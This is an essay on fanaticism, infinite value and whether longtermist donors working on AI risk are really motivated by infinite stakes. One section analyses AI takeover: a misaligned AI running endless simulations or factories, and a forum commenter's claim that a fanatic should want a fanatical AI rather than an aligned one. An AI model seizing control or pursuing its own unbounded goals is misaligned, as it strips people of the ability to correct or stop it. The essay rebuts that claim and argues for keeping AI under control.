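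Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that people could rule out uncapped theories altogether. He agrees with the philosopher Monton that one can always imagine another orphan who would benefit, and that this child's well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. Even someone persuaded by the arguments for a cap can hardly be certain that this view is wrong.

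Baker concludes that people should be less willing to handle moral uncertainty by averaging across theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines some alternatives. Using the median of the theories' evaluations avoids fanaticism completely, and trimming extreme evaluations before averaging partly avoids it. Another option is to follow only the theory you find most likely. But if that theory ranks two policies equally, you must be indifferent between them, even when every other theory you take seriously favours the same one. I think this is a significant drawback, but it may be less serious than letting a theory you almost entirely reject determine what you do.

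### Ignoring small probabilities

Monton would avoid fanaticism by ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, an idea that goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The simple version of this rule fails because it can also dismiss likely benefits. Suppose the devil offers you a 50% chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so the rule would have you ignore all of them and therefore the whole offer.

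A better version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. But near the edge of either slice, tiny differences in probability matter more than anything else. A chance of creating 10<sup>80</sup> good lives could be no better than a chance of creating one, because the first probability is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is just above it.

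Tail discounting also does little to weaken the case for existential risk work, as Tarsney explains. Survival and extinction both have substantial probabilities with or without this work, which slightly shifts the balance between them. If the risk is 50%, a reduction of any size falls in the middle of the probability range, where tail discounting changes nothing. A tail discounter will therefore sacrifice as much for it as someone who maximises expected value. The philosophers Kosonen and Cibinel make many of the same points about discounting.

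The same reasoning applies to infinite value. If a person thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity's future will be infinitely good, setting aside the best 0.01% of outcomes doesn't remove that possibility, and the slightest increase in the 10% still outweighs any finite good. If they put the total chance at one in a million, all the infinitely good outcomes are among those set aside and can only break ties between otherwise equal options. Setting aside the best outcomes therefore prevents infinite value from dominating only for people who think it is very unlikely overall, however little their own actions affect its probability. Bostrom raises a related worry that a probability threshold low enough to include nuclear accidents would also include infinite worlds, because an infinite universe is more likely than a meltdown at any particular reactor.

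Any cut-off also gives too much influence to the possibilities just above it. A donation to a bednet charity could save a child from malaria. Much less probably, the child could grow up to cure cancer, or a shipment of nets could set off a war. Less probably still, the child could discover a route to other dimensions and rescue or destroy more people than there are atoms in the visible universe. If the numbers at stake grow faster than the probabilities shrink, each less likely possibility can outweigh all the more likely ones combined, and the total swings between good and bad as more possibilities are included. Someone who ignores possibilities with odds below one in a trillion will then get an answer that depends mostly on those with odds of about one in a trillion.

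### Leaving infinite outcomes out

A person could instead calculate expected value after leaving out every possible world that contains infinite value, whatever its probability. Bostrom calls this rule "infinity shades". Unlike a ceiling, it lets someone keep accepting tiny chances of huge finite value.

Bostrom objects with a case that could easily happen. You run a research council and must choose between two groups of physicists. The Oxford group wants to study a theory on which the universe is infinite, and the Cambridge group a theory on which it is finite. Funding a theory does more good if the theory turns out to be true. You think Oxford has the slightly stronger application, but your shades hide the worlds in which Oxford's theory is most likely to succeed, so you fund Cambridge.

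The rule has an odder consequence for anyone who reached infinity obsession through small trades. Under infinity shades, a one-in-a-trillion chance of eternal happiness is worth nothing, while the same chance of one happy week is worth something, so the person must prefer the chance of the week. They must also explain why a future of 10<sup>45</sup> lives deserves enormous weight if a never-ending future deserves none.

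Giving infinite outcomes a probability of exactly zero would let every principle in Beckstead and Thomas's argument stand and leave nothing infinite to pursue. But Carlsmith points out in *On infinite ethics* that no evidence could then raise that probability, because updating multiplies it and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. If physicists announced a way to support life forever, someone who had started at zero would have to keep disbelieving them however good the experiments were.

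People may find it easier to accept that the universe is infinite but humans can affect only a finite part of it. In that case, Tarsney and Wilkinson's comparisons leave out the part nobody can affect, and longtermists could go on counting future lives as before.

This only helps someone who is sure that the limit holds. Tarsney and Wilkinson give infinite improvements absolute priority, so if someone sees even a small chance of affecting infinitely many lives, and one option clearly raises that chance, finite lives no longer affect the choice. Leaving out infinite outcomes doesn't guarantee a usable answer about finite ones either, because, as Wilkinson argues, their expected value may be undefined.

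### Declining to take a side

A fanatic thinks reason requires people to accept some tiny chance of a large enough good, while an anti-fanatic thinks it requires them to refuse, at least when the chance is small enough. Tarsney suggests a position between the two, on which reason may require neither accepting nor refusing.

He reaches this conclusion by showing that a thorough anti-fanatic has cyclic preferences. To cover cases like extinction risk, anti-fanatics must ignore small shifts in probability as well as small probabilities, and must sometimes prefer a guaranteed improvement to a small shift, however much the shift is worth. Imagine a lottery with three equally likely tickets, and suppose that one in three counts as a small probability. Each trade adds one unit of value to every ticket but takes four units from one of them.

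| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The anti-fanatic likes every trade, because it brings a sure gain and risks a loss on only one ticket. But after three trades they are worse off than at the start, whichever ticket comes up. The same is true after a million trades with a million tickets, where the chance of a loss on each trade is a realistic one in a million. To avoid this result, the anti-fanatic would have to deny that getting a better outcome for certain is preferable to getting a worse one for certain, or claim that some outcome is so good that nothing could improve it.

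Tarsney's alternative is to have no settled preference between a sure gain and a small shift in probability. Someone with this attitude may accept the first two trades, as long as they treat their past choices as binding, but will then refuse the third because it would leave them with something they know to be worse than what they started with. They can turn down tiny chances of huge value for a very long time without trading in a circle, and they are not obliged to pursue infinite value.

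The weaker standard in *Exceeding Expectations*, which rules out only stochastically dominated options, has a similar effect. People are very uncertain how much value the universe contains apart from what they do. When they include that uncertainty in the total value of each option, the one with higher expected value often gives a better chance of reaching any given total, so the standard requires them to take it. The standard therefore preserves much of ordinary expected value reasoning, but it doesn't require anyone to take an option whose advantage depends on a sufficiently small chance of an extreme payoff.

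The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) offers a more relaxed reply to Beckstead and Thomas. It argues that people can sometimes violate decision theory without being irrational, and can do without it where it leads to paradox or bad results. This is a reasonable attitude towards the devil's tickets, but it is less useful to a longtermist, whose case may depend on trusting the theory with 10<sup>24</sup> lives. They would need to explain why it works for that number and fails for larger ones.

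### What remains of claims (a) and (d)

Fanaticism alone doesn't imply claim (a). The claim does follow, more or less as Shah put it, for a person who also accepts all of the following:

- Infinite value has some probability above zero, and is better than any finite value.
- Betterness is transitive, and the two dominance principles in Beckstead and Thomas's argument hold.
- The infinite goods at stake are equally good, and the available actions don't differ in their chances of infinite harm.
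- The available actions differ in how likely they make infinite value.
- People ought to choose the best option open to them.

The condition most likely to fail is that all infinite outcomes are equally good. If one endless future is better than another, a slightly lower chance of the better one may be worth more than a higher chance of the other. The person should then still pursue infinite value, but not simply maximise its probability. If actions also affect the chance of infinite harm, the person needs something like Bostrom's extended decision rule.

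The last condition matters because Beckstead and Thomas rank options without claiming that people must always choose the best one. In a forum post, Wilkinson defined fanaticism as a requirement to choose the risky option, but he later defined it as only the claim that this option is better. Someone who thinks that morality leaves room for a private life, or forbids certain means, can accept fanaticism in the later sense without devoting everything to pursuing infinite value. But these considerations rarely apply when the same person is deciding which charity should get money they have already set aside for doing good.

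A longtermist who accepts fanaticism as part of risk-neutral totalism will find it hard to reject the other conditions. The ceiling and the small-probability threshold both reject fanaticism, so they don't help someone who wants to keep it. Infinity shades and zero credence are compatible with fanaticism, but infinity shades require preferring a chance of a happy week to the same chance of eternity, and zero credence requires certainty about physics that nobody has. Shah was therefore largely right that people who accept fanaticism should pursue infinite value, though not always by making it as probable as possible.

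Claim (d) is that longtermists who don't accept fanaticism shouldn't use "fanaticism is fine" to persuade others. This is ordinary honesty if they really don't accept it. An advocate who puts a ceiling on value can't argue for longtermism by saying that ceilings are absurd. An advocate who holds Tarsney's middle position can say that taking a long shot is permissible, but not that buying bednets instead is a mistake.

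Some advocates may accept the finite principle without ever having thought about infinity. Their argument could still be sound, because its soundness doesn't depend on whether they have considered all its implications. But a listener who objects to tiny probabilities would surely want to know that the argument also supports Dyson's Wager.

Advocates can also discuss the problem without endorsing fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas find recklessness, timidity and intransitivity all deeply unpalatable, and Greaves and MacAskill call research on non-fanatical theories embryonic and draw only a tentative conclusion. Someone who is 30% confident in fanaticism can honestly tell a listener that rejecting it has serious costs. (If they handle moral uncertainty by expected utility, though, the 30% is already enough to make them reckless.)

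An advocate who sincerely accepts fanaticism may defend it to show that AI safety is worth funding because 10<sup>24</sup> future lives are at stake. The defence may not win agreement on this, because a listener who accepts fanaticism and gives any credence to infinite value no longer has a reason to care about that number. The listener needs to know whether AI safety raises the chance of infinite value more than anything else the money could buy.

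## Would someone pursuing infinite value work on AI risk?

Work on AI risk can serve the infinite motive only if people's actions now could affect an infinite amount of value. This looks doubtful because the universe is heading towards heat death, when no usable energy will remain and nothing will be able to live or compute. No signal travels faster than light, so our descendants can reach only a limited region before then. Tarsney and Wilkinson regard this as substantial evidence that people can affect only a finite part of the universe, even if the whole is infinite.

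### The case that reachable value is finite

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, try to turn these limits into a general result, starting with economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10<sup>860</sup> times its present size in 100,000 years. But in that time people could settle little more than our own galaxy. The galaxy and its surroundings contain about 3 × 10<sup>42</sup> kilograms of matter. Even if all of it turned into human bodies at once, making 4 × 10<sup>40</sup> people who each produced $1 million worth of goods a year, the economy would have grown by an average of only 0.08% a year over the whole period.

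The same reasoning applies to value of any kind. A limited region with a limited amount of energy can be in only finitely many different states. If someone ranks those states from worst to best, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst. If value adds up across individuals, there are only finitely many individuals to count, because each one needs some matter.

In a finite world, very large numbers can express the preference that some people describe by calling one good infinitely better than another. Suppose a world can hold at most nine units of each of three goods, and someone would give up any amount of the lesser goods for one more unit of a better one. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 reproduce that preference exactly, because nine units of each of the two lesser goods add up to only 99.

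### Possible ways round the limits

All of this assumes that current physics is roughly right and that the physical limits have no exceptions. Tarsney and Wilkinson list several hypotheses under which we could still causally affect infinitely many lives.

People might achieve infinite value by learning to create new universes. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that universes give rise to other universes. If a civilisation could trigger this process, life could continue after our own universe ran down.

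Another is a computer that finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the first step took half a second and each later step took half as long as the one before, the machine would finish them all within a second. It could then simulate infinitely many minds long before heat death. But the steps would soon have to be shorter than any process known to physics.

A third possibility needs much less new science. After heat death, particles will still move at random, and if time never ends, they will now and then happen to form a working brain, or even a galaxy. Physicists call such accidental minds Boltzmann brains. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider this by far the closest of these ideas to established physics, although some physicists reject any theory that predicts such brains. (On such a theory, an observer would be more likely to be a random fluctuation with false memories than a creature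 that evolved.)

However, nobody can predictably influence these brains. A donation made today might change which ones appear, but the donor has no evidence about how, so the probability of any particular brain is the same whatever the donor does. Sandberg and Manheim note one exception, which is that if someone could make the vacuum collapse into a more stable state, this would destroy space-time as we know it and the brains would never form. That would be infinitely good if the brains' experiences would have been bad overall, and infinitely bad if they would have been good.

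### Influence through distant copies

*On infinite ethics* describes another route that relies on fairly ordinary cosmology but an unusual theory of choice. Suppose you can either give $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. An infinite universe probably contains infinitely many people almost exactly like you, facing almost exactly the same choice. You can't send them a message, but if you donate, that is strong evidence that they donate too. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes they are evidence for, so it treats your donation as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. Causal decision theory counts only what your act brings about, which is one life saved and one holiday missed.

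Carlsmith thinks this is the most plausible way for anyone to do infinite good, because he thinks the cosmology and some theory of this kind are both fairly likely to be right. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that even a small credence in evidential decision theory might be enough, if people treat uncertainty about decision theories like uncertainty about facts.

On this view, a donor who gives to AI safety makes infinitely many civilisations slightly safer, and no one needs to invent a new kind of computer. But a donor who buys bednets also saves infinitely many children. Bostrom suggests comparing the two by the density of value, roughly the average amount of value in each region of the universe. The better donation is then the one that does more good per donor, so the donor still has to do the finite calculation.

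Bostrom sees this as a possible advantage. The link between saving one drowning child and infinitely many similar rescues is much stronger than any link between present actions and the machines of a distant civilisation. Ordinary good deeds might therefore outweigh far-fetched projects aimed at infinite value, unless some infinities are larger and take priority. Carlsmith expects stranger consequences, because a person's choices may also be correlated with those of distant beings who are nothing like them.

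### Is a small chance enough?

Sandberg and Manheim accept that physics could be mistaken, but they give two reasons not to expect much from such a mistake. New theories usually build on old ones, as when Einstein explained gravity further without getting rid of it. Physicists have also tended to discover stricter limits over time. Relativity forbids motions that Newton's mechanics allowed, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can measure or control.

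This is good evidence that the chance of infinite influence is low, but a low chance is enough for the infinite motive. Carlsmith makes this point about new physics and unusual decision theories, and he thinks no one can completely rule out either. One reader of *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum post about Sandberg and Manheim's paper, put the chance that physics is wrong in the relevant way above 0.1%, which they thought too high to dismiss as far-fetched. Bostrom adds that the speed of light may not be enough to keep our influence finite. If the universe is infinite in space and goes through endless cycles, an effect could reach infinitely many places without travelling faster than light.

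In the comments under *On infinite ethics*, Manheim objected that nobody has time to examine every theory that might be true, and that infinite scenarios attract academic attention partly because they are interesting. He therefore wants stronger evidence that they are relevant before people spend time on them. That is a sensible way to plan research, but someone who already accepts that any chance of infinite value is better than any finite good can't ignore even a 0.1% chance on those grounds.

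### Will the universe last for ever?

Boltzmann brains also need a universe that never ends. In the standard model of cosmology, the universe never ends because dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of space, has a constant strength. Recent measurements by the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) suggest that dark energy is weakening. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reports that the expansion is still speeding up. But Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, explains that if the weakening continues, gravity might eventually pull everything back together in a Big Crunch, which he calls a "remote possibility".

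Physicists usually want a result of five sigma before they announce a discovery, meaning chance alone would produce it less than once in a million times. One of DESI's own analyses reached 4.2 sigma, or about one in 40,000. More recent assessments are lower. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) gives 3.2 to 3.4 sigma once supernovae are included, and *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) gives about 3, or one in 370. Cosmologists disagree about the result. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, who is convinced by it, and George Efstathiou, who is sure that DESI's researchers have misinterpreted it.

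Even if dark energy is weakening now, its future is hard to predict. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, use a model in which the universe collapses at the age of 33 billion years, about 20 billion years from now. Using another model, Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, find a 93.8% preference for a future change that may end in collapse. Both results depend on their models being right. According to *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (2026), the usual formula for changing dark energy can give physically impossible results in the far future.

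A collapse would rule out endless Boltzmann brains, but infinite value might still be possible. A newly created universe might outlast ours, and the physicist Frank Tipler has argued that a collapsing universe could provide enough energy for infinitely many computations before the end. If dark energy faded away without a collapse, a 1979 idea of Freeman Dyson's might become relevant again. He calculated that life in an ever-colder universe could continue for ever on a finite supply of energy by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating in between. Constant dark energy prevents this because it keeps space slightly above absolute zero.

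### Why survival comes first

Nobody can create a universe or build an infinite computer today, so anyone who wants these projects to succeed needs capable people to exist later. Bostrom uses this idea to defend his extended decision rule against the charge that it would recommend bizarre behaviour. Suppose that by far the most likely route to infinite value is that our descendants discover new physics and use it to create infinitely many people in an otherwise finite universe. The rule would then favour whatever makes it most likely that such descendants will exist and use their power well. It would therefore probably recommend ending world hunger and avoiding genocide, which is fairly conventional advice.

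Bostrom calls this a naturalistic stabilizing assumption, because it stops speculation about infinity from leading the rule to strange recommendations. The discovery can be unlikely, as long as some actions make it more likely than others do.

Carlsmith gives similar advice because people understand infinite value so poorly. He thinks a proper theory of it would require solving physics, cosmology and decision theory, and perhaps using concepts that present-day humans can't grasp. He concludes that people are in no position to choose an infinite project now. In his view, the best they can do is "to help our species make it to a wise and empowered future" and leave the choice to their successors.

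Tarsney and Wilkinson argue that infinite stakes can strengthen the case for longtermism. Raising humanity's chance of surviving the coming century also raises its chance of developing technology that could create infinitely many lives. This makes infinitely many possible people slightly more likely to exist, which Tarsney and Wilkinson rank above any finite benefit. If AI is the greatest threat to survival this century, as Ord's estimates suggest, AI safety is an obvious place to start.

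### Would physics research do more?

Survival isn't the only thing that affects the chance of infinite value. Let *s* be the probability that humanity survives long enough to attempt an infinite project. Let *g* be the probability that a surviving humanity creates infinite good, and *b* the probability that it creates infinite bad. If nothing else could produce infinite value, the quantity that Bostrom's rule maximises is

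*s*(*g* − *b*).

Suppose *s* is 90%, *g* is 3 in a million and *b* is 1 in a million. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 2 in a million, or 2 in 100 million. If physicists could raise *g* from 3 to 3.03 in a million, that would add slightly more: 0.9 × 0.03 in a million, or 2.7 in 100 million. So if *g* is tiny and research could increase it substantially, physics may look like a better investment than safety.

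Bostrom says his rule might make research into infinite scenarios a top priority, since even a slight improvement in our understanding of them would be enormously valuable. But he adds that people might improve that understanding indirectly, by making society richer, fairer and better educated.

Preventing extinction has an advantage over physics research because extinction can't be reversed. If humanity survives, later physicists will have better instruments and perhaps centuries to work, so a discovery made now may only bring forward something they would have found anyway. Physics should come first only if early research changes what people eventually achieve, for instance by revealing that an opportunity will soon disappear.

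### Would religion do more?

Religion may offer a more direct route to infinite value. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that all believers in a certain religion, and only those believers, will live happily for ever. Converting one person then raises that person's chance of eternal happiness by one in a billion, which is ten million times the 10<sup>−16</sup> increase that the $10,000 cheque was supposed to buy for humanity.

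Whether this makes conversion better than AI safety depends on how one counts value. Under Bostrom's rule, a new convert to an existing religion adds nothing. If the religion is true, earlier believers are already enjoying eternal life, so the world contains infinite good with or without the convert. Under that rule, it would make more sense to worship a god whom nobody worships yet. But if one compares options location by location, as Tarsney and Wilkinson do, and treats each day of a life as a separate location, the convert does count, because infinitely many days would go better.

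Religious assumptions could support the same work as the naturalistic assumption. Bostrom imagines a God who judges humanity as a whole, giving everyone eternal life if people behave well enough and ending the world soon if they don't. Bostrom's rule would then recommend ordinary moral behaviour. A long defence of fanaticism on the Effective Altruism Forum argues instead that if humanity survives, more people will be born, and more of them will have a chance of reaching heaven. It therefore recommends giving to longtermist charities, but leaves open whether a fanatic should also try to become religious.

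Carlsmith would be nervous about anyone who left a job preventing pandemics to help humanity escape from a simulation, or who became a Catholic because Catholicism seemed slightly more likely than other religions. He doesn't trust people today, including himself, to reason well about such things. A fanatic can accept that warning as a reason to make plans that still work if some of the reasoning is wrong. But the warning doesn't show that religion has a lower chance of producing infinite value than AI safety.

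### When the probabilities don't cancel

As described earlier, Bostrom argues that a donor can't ignore religions and other speculative routes just because, for every god who rewards an action, another might punish it. These possibilities would have to cancel exactly, and people's hunches about them are far too uneven for that.

This is a serious problem for someone who wants to give to AI safety, because the cheque has such a small effect. A hunch that some other use of the money is better by just one part in 10<sup>15</sup> would be ten times as large as that effect. A donor who feels slightly more respect for one religious tradition than another could easily have such a hunch. The donor may still conclude that AI safety is best overall, but not by considering survival alone.

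Bostrom's stabilizing assumption avoids this problem only if the technological route is much more likely than all the others, and he doesn't claim to have shown that it is. He warns that anyone who follows his rule without such an assumption must be prepared for some unpalatable advice, although he thinks the practical results may not be very radical.

The forum post defending fanaticism deals with Pascal's mugging in a similar way. Giving the mugger your money has some chance of producing infinite value, but so does giving it to charity or even spending it on yourself. The post argues that these other chances are probably greater. That may be right, but it again compares very small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

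### Who would control an infinite future?

The argument for survival assumes that survivors are more likely to create infinite good than infinite bad. If *b* were greater than *g* in the formula above, making humanity more likely to survive would make things worse. Someone who expected this would first need to improve the values or institutions of the people who might have the power to create infinite good or bad. Tarsney and Wilkinson mention such improvements as another way present choices could have infinite effects.

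AI makes the question harder because a takeover could leave a very capable system in control of the future. If a pandemic killed everyone, nobody would create infinite value of either kind unless another intelligent species appeared. But a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, might start infinite projects of its own. If its goals have no upper limit, the argument that leads a human fanatic from enormous finite value to infinite value would also apply to the AI. It might try to build endless factories or run endless simulations for reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare.

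The benefit of preventing a takeover then depends on what the AI would do. The table uses invented numbers to show what Bostrom's rule implies about shifting one percentage point of probability from AI takeover to human control. As before, it assumes that a surviving humanity's net chance of creating infinite good, *g* − *b*, is two in a million.

| What the misaligned AI would probably do | Its net chance of creating infinite good | Gain from preventing takeover |
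|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters morally | 0 | 2 in 100 million |
| Create infinite suffering | −1 in a million | 3 in 100 million |
| Create infinite good as often as humans would | 2 in a million | 0 |
| Create infinite good more often than humans would | 5 in a million | −3 in 100 million |

In the first case, preventing a takeover is worth exactly as much as preventing an extinction that leaves nobody behind. In the second, it is worth 50% more. The second case could arise if an AI ran endless simulations of minds for some practical purpose and didn't care that they suffered. In the last case, someone who follows the rule should want the AI to take over.

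The last case is more plausible under Bostrom's rule than it sounds, because the rule is barely sensitive to quality, which is a reason to distrust it. An endless human civilisation with one bad life in every billion doesn't count as an infinite good, as explained earlier, but a machine's endless copies of one mildly pleasant experience would. Someone who gives infinite goods different sizes, as Ord does, could still prefer the human future if it was better and not much less likely.

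The infinite motive may also change how bad it would be for humans to lose most of the universe to an AI. On a view that adds up finite value, certain control of one galaxy is worth the same as a one-in-a-billion chance of controlling a billion. Carlsmith reports Nick Beckstead's suggestion that a civilisation with a billion galaxies may not be a billion times more likely to succeed at an infinite project than a civilisation with one. One galaxy might be enough to create a new universe. If so, an agreement that gave an AI nearly everything but guaranteed humans a small share could preserve most of the chance of infinite good.

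### Should a fanatic want a fanatical AI?

The forum post defending fanaticism accepts that a fanatic's only aim should be to make infinite value as likely as possible. One commenter doubted that this would lead to the usual longtermist causes. The commenter argued that a fanatic wouldn't really care whether people settled the stars and lived happily, and should support a stable totalitarian nightmare if it had a slightly better chance of producing infinite value. The commenter thought the best plan might be to fill the universe with computers that spend most of the universe's remaining lifetime working out how to produce infinite value under every possible theory of reality, and concluded that a fanatic should want a fanatical AI rather than an aligned one.

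The post's author replied that one of the likelier sources of infinite value is a God who lets people strengthen an eternal relationship with one another by helping each other, in which case conventional good deeds are usually best. He also thought that people should be uncertain about ethics, and should therefore want an AI to reflect on it before acting.

The first reply won't persuade anyone who finds other sources of infinite value more likely. The second is stronger. The designers of a fanatical AI would have to tell it which infinite futures are better than others, and philosophers can't yet do that. An AI that followed Bostrom's rule literally might give up a nearly perfect endless civilisation for a tiny chance of Carlsmith's eternal lizard. If it misjudged which outcomes were good, it could create infinite suffering, and people might be unable to stop it.

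A fanatic can also be patient. Starting an infinite future a thousand years late would lose only a finite amount of value, which a fanatic would give up for even a slightly better chance of getting the future right. Delay is a mistake only if the danger of a catastrophe in the meantime outweighs the value of what people would learn. That is a reason to keep AI under control while people work out what to ask of it.

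Even a fanatic who wanted to build such an AI immediately would need to make it pursue infinite good reliably. Researchers today face the same technical problem in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and nobody has fully solved it. The fanatic would therefore have good reason to support much of the same safety research, but would disagree with most others in the field about what the AI should eventually do.

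## Which choices would tell the two motives apart?

Donors with any of the three motives may send the same $10,000 cheque to an AI safety group. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith describes an extreme case, an infinite fanatic who kisses her children and prevents genocides. Nobody watching her could tell that she does it all "for the lizard, or for something at least as large".

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a donor has the infinite motive. If donors with each of the three motives are equally likely to fund AI safety, your estimate should stay at 10% after she funds it. A choice is evidence of motive only if people with different motives make it at different rates. Suppose the donor could instead fund research into creating new universes, and that half of the people with the infinite motive would prefer this, compared with one in a hundred of everyone else. If she chooses the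 universe research, the probability that she has the infinite motive rises from 10% to about 85%. If she turns it down, it falls to about 5%.

Derek Parfit asked which is worse, the step from peace to a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity or the step from that war to one that kills everyone. Anyone who picks the second step is probably counting the future generations who would never live. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, 2019) reports experiments in which most lay people given a similar comparison did not find extinction uniquely bad. But the question can't distinguish the infinite motive from the large-finite motive, because people with either would give the same answer.

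### One budget, three choices

An invented example can separate the two motives. A donor can fund only one of two projects. An AI safety project would raise humanity's chance of survival by 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one in 10,000. Research into creating universes would not change the chance of survival, but would add 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> to the probability of infinite value. If humanity survives, there will be 10<sup>24</sup> future lives and a one-in-ten-billion (10<sup>−10</sup>) chance of infinite value. Neither project affects the chance of infinite harm.

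The safety project adds 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> = 10<sup>−14</sup> to the probability of infinite value, half as much as the universe research adds. A donor with the infinite motive therefore funds the research, while one with the large-finite motive funds the safety project, which is worth 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> future lives in expectation.

A donor with the ordinary-stakes motive would also fund the safety project, because one ten-thousandth of eight billion people is 800,000 lives. We can tell this donor from the one with the large-finite motive by adding a third project at the same price, a refuge where 1,000 people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. The refuge raises humanity's chance of survival by 1.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

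| Project | Present lives saved | Future lives gained | Added chance of infinite value | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 800,000 | 10<sup>20</sup> | 10<sup>−14</sup> | Donor with the ordinary-stakes motive |
| Refuge | 0.15 | 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | Donor with the large-finite motive |
| Universe research | 0 | 0 | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | Donor with the infinite motive |

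If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, the universe research only needs to increase a surviving humanity's chance of infinite value by one part in 4,000 to be the better choice.

However, this result is sensitive to the donor's estimates. If she thinks a surviving humanity has a two-in-ten-billion chance of infinite value, the refuge adds 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> and beats the research, so the two motives lead to the same choice. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of two, so an observer would have to ask for the donor's own estimates before inferring her motive from what she funds.

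### Changing the circumstances

Another approach is to change one fact about the donor's situation and see whether she changes her mind. The table gives the predictions for someone who currently supports work on AI risk.

| What changes | Infinite motive | Large-finite motive | Ordinary-stakes motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated future shrinks a quadrillionfold | Carries on, if infinite value is still as likely | Switches to bednets | Carries on |
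| The chance of success falls a trillionfold | Carries on, unless something else now raises the chance of infinite value more | Carries on if the future holds 10<sup>24</sup> lives, but stops if it holds far fewer | Stops |
| The finite cost grows without limit | Pays any finite cost | Stops when the cost exceeds the expected gain | Stops much sooner |
| Governments delay AI by decades | Approves if this makes infinite value at all more likely | Approves if the lower risk outweighs the lost time | Objects, if AI would greatly extend people's lives and the risk isn't extreme |
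| Humanity becomes safe | Looks for the most promising infinite project | Tries to create as many good lives as possible | Improves the lives of people then alive |

**Size of the future.** On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves a trillion lives if the future holds 10<sup>24</sup> lives, but only 0.001 lives if it holds a billion, far fewer than bednets would save. One commenter under Thornley's digest called 10<sup>24</sup> the key assumption and said it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude. That uncertainty should worry someone with the large-finite motive, but it makes no difference to someone who only wants infinite value.

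**Chance of success.** Even after a trillionfold fall in the chance of success, $100 would save one life in expectation if the future holds 10<sup>24</sup> lives. That is forty times as many as $100 spent on bednets would save. If the donor expects only 10<sup>18</sup> lives, her $100 would save a millionth of a life, and she should stop.

**Size of the sacrifice.** In the invented example, the AI safety project was worth 800,000 present lives or 10<sup>20</sup> future ones. A donor with the ordinary-stakes motive would give up at most 800,000 lives for it, and a donor with the large-finite motive at most 10<sup>20</sup>. No real sacrifice could reach 10<sup>20</sup> lives, because only eight billion people are alive, but an observer could ask about a project with a much smaller effect. A project that raised the chance of survival by 10<sup>−20</sup> would be worth 10,000 future lives, so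 only a donor with the infinite motive would give up 20,000 lives for it. This has to remain a thought experiment, because nobody could know that a real project had so small an effect. The sacrifice should also be good that the donor forgoes, such as bednets she doesn't buy. If it involved killing people, she might refuse because she thinks killing is wrong, whatever her motive.

**Delay.** Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it whenever

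(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom then allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and safety research makes slow progress.

The large-finite motive allows much longer delays. If humanity could have a billion good years, a 30-year delay gives up at most three parts in 100 million of that future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces existential risk by more than that. If the delay reduced the risk by only one in a billion, someone with the large-finite motive would reject it, but someone with the infinite motive could still approve.

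Bostrom's model also suggests a way to check whether someone opposes a delay for the sake of people now alive. Suppose doctors were about to slow ageing by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does today. People who objected to the delay because they didn't want to die before AI arrived might accept it, while a longtermist would have little reason to change their mind.

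**Safety.** Malde's test comes once humanity has dealt with the dangers and can decide what to do next. He thought people might well pursue infinite value then, using whichever method was most likely to succeed. He guessed they would look into creating infinitely many digital people with extremely high utility. Suppose a safe civilisation expects 10<sup>24</sup> more lives and could devote half its resources, giving up 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> of those lives, to a project with a one-in-ten-billion chance of infinite value. Someone with the large-finite motive would refuse, while someone with the infinite motive would agree unless waiting or another project offered a better chance.

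This is a clean test because survival no longer gives everyone a reason to do the same thing. But the people who take it may not be those whose motives Shah and Malde were discussing, and those who are may have changed their minds by then. A donor can still answer a simpler version today by saying what she would fund if someone solved AI risk tomorrow.

### What a refusal shows

A refusal can be better evidence of someone's motive than a donation. As Bostrom said of Pascal's wager, people who won't stake everything on a tiny chance of Heaven evidently lack an infinitely strong preference for it. Similarly, a longtermist who turns down a slightly higher chance of infinite value for some finite good probably doesn't have the infinite motive.

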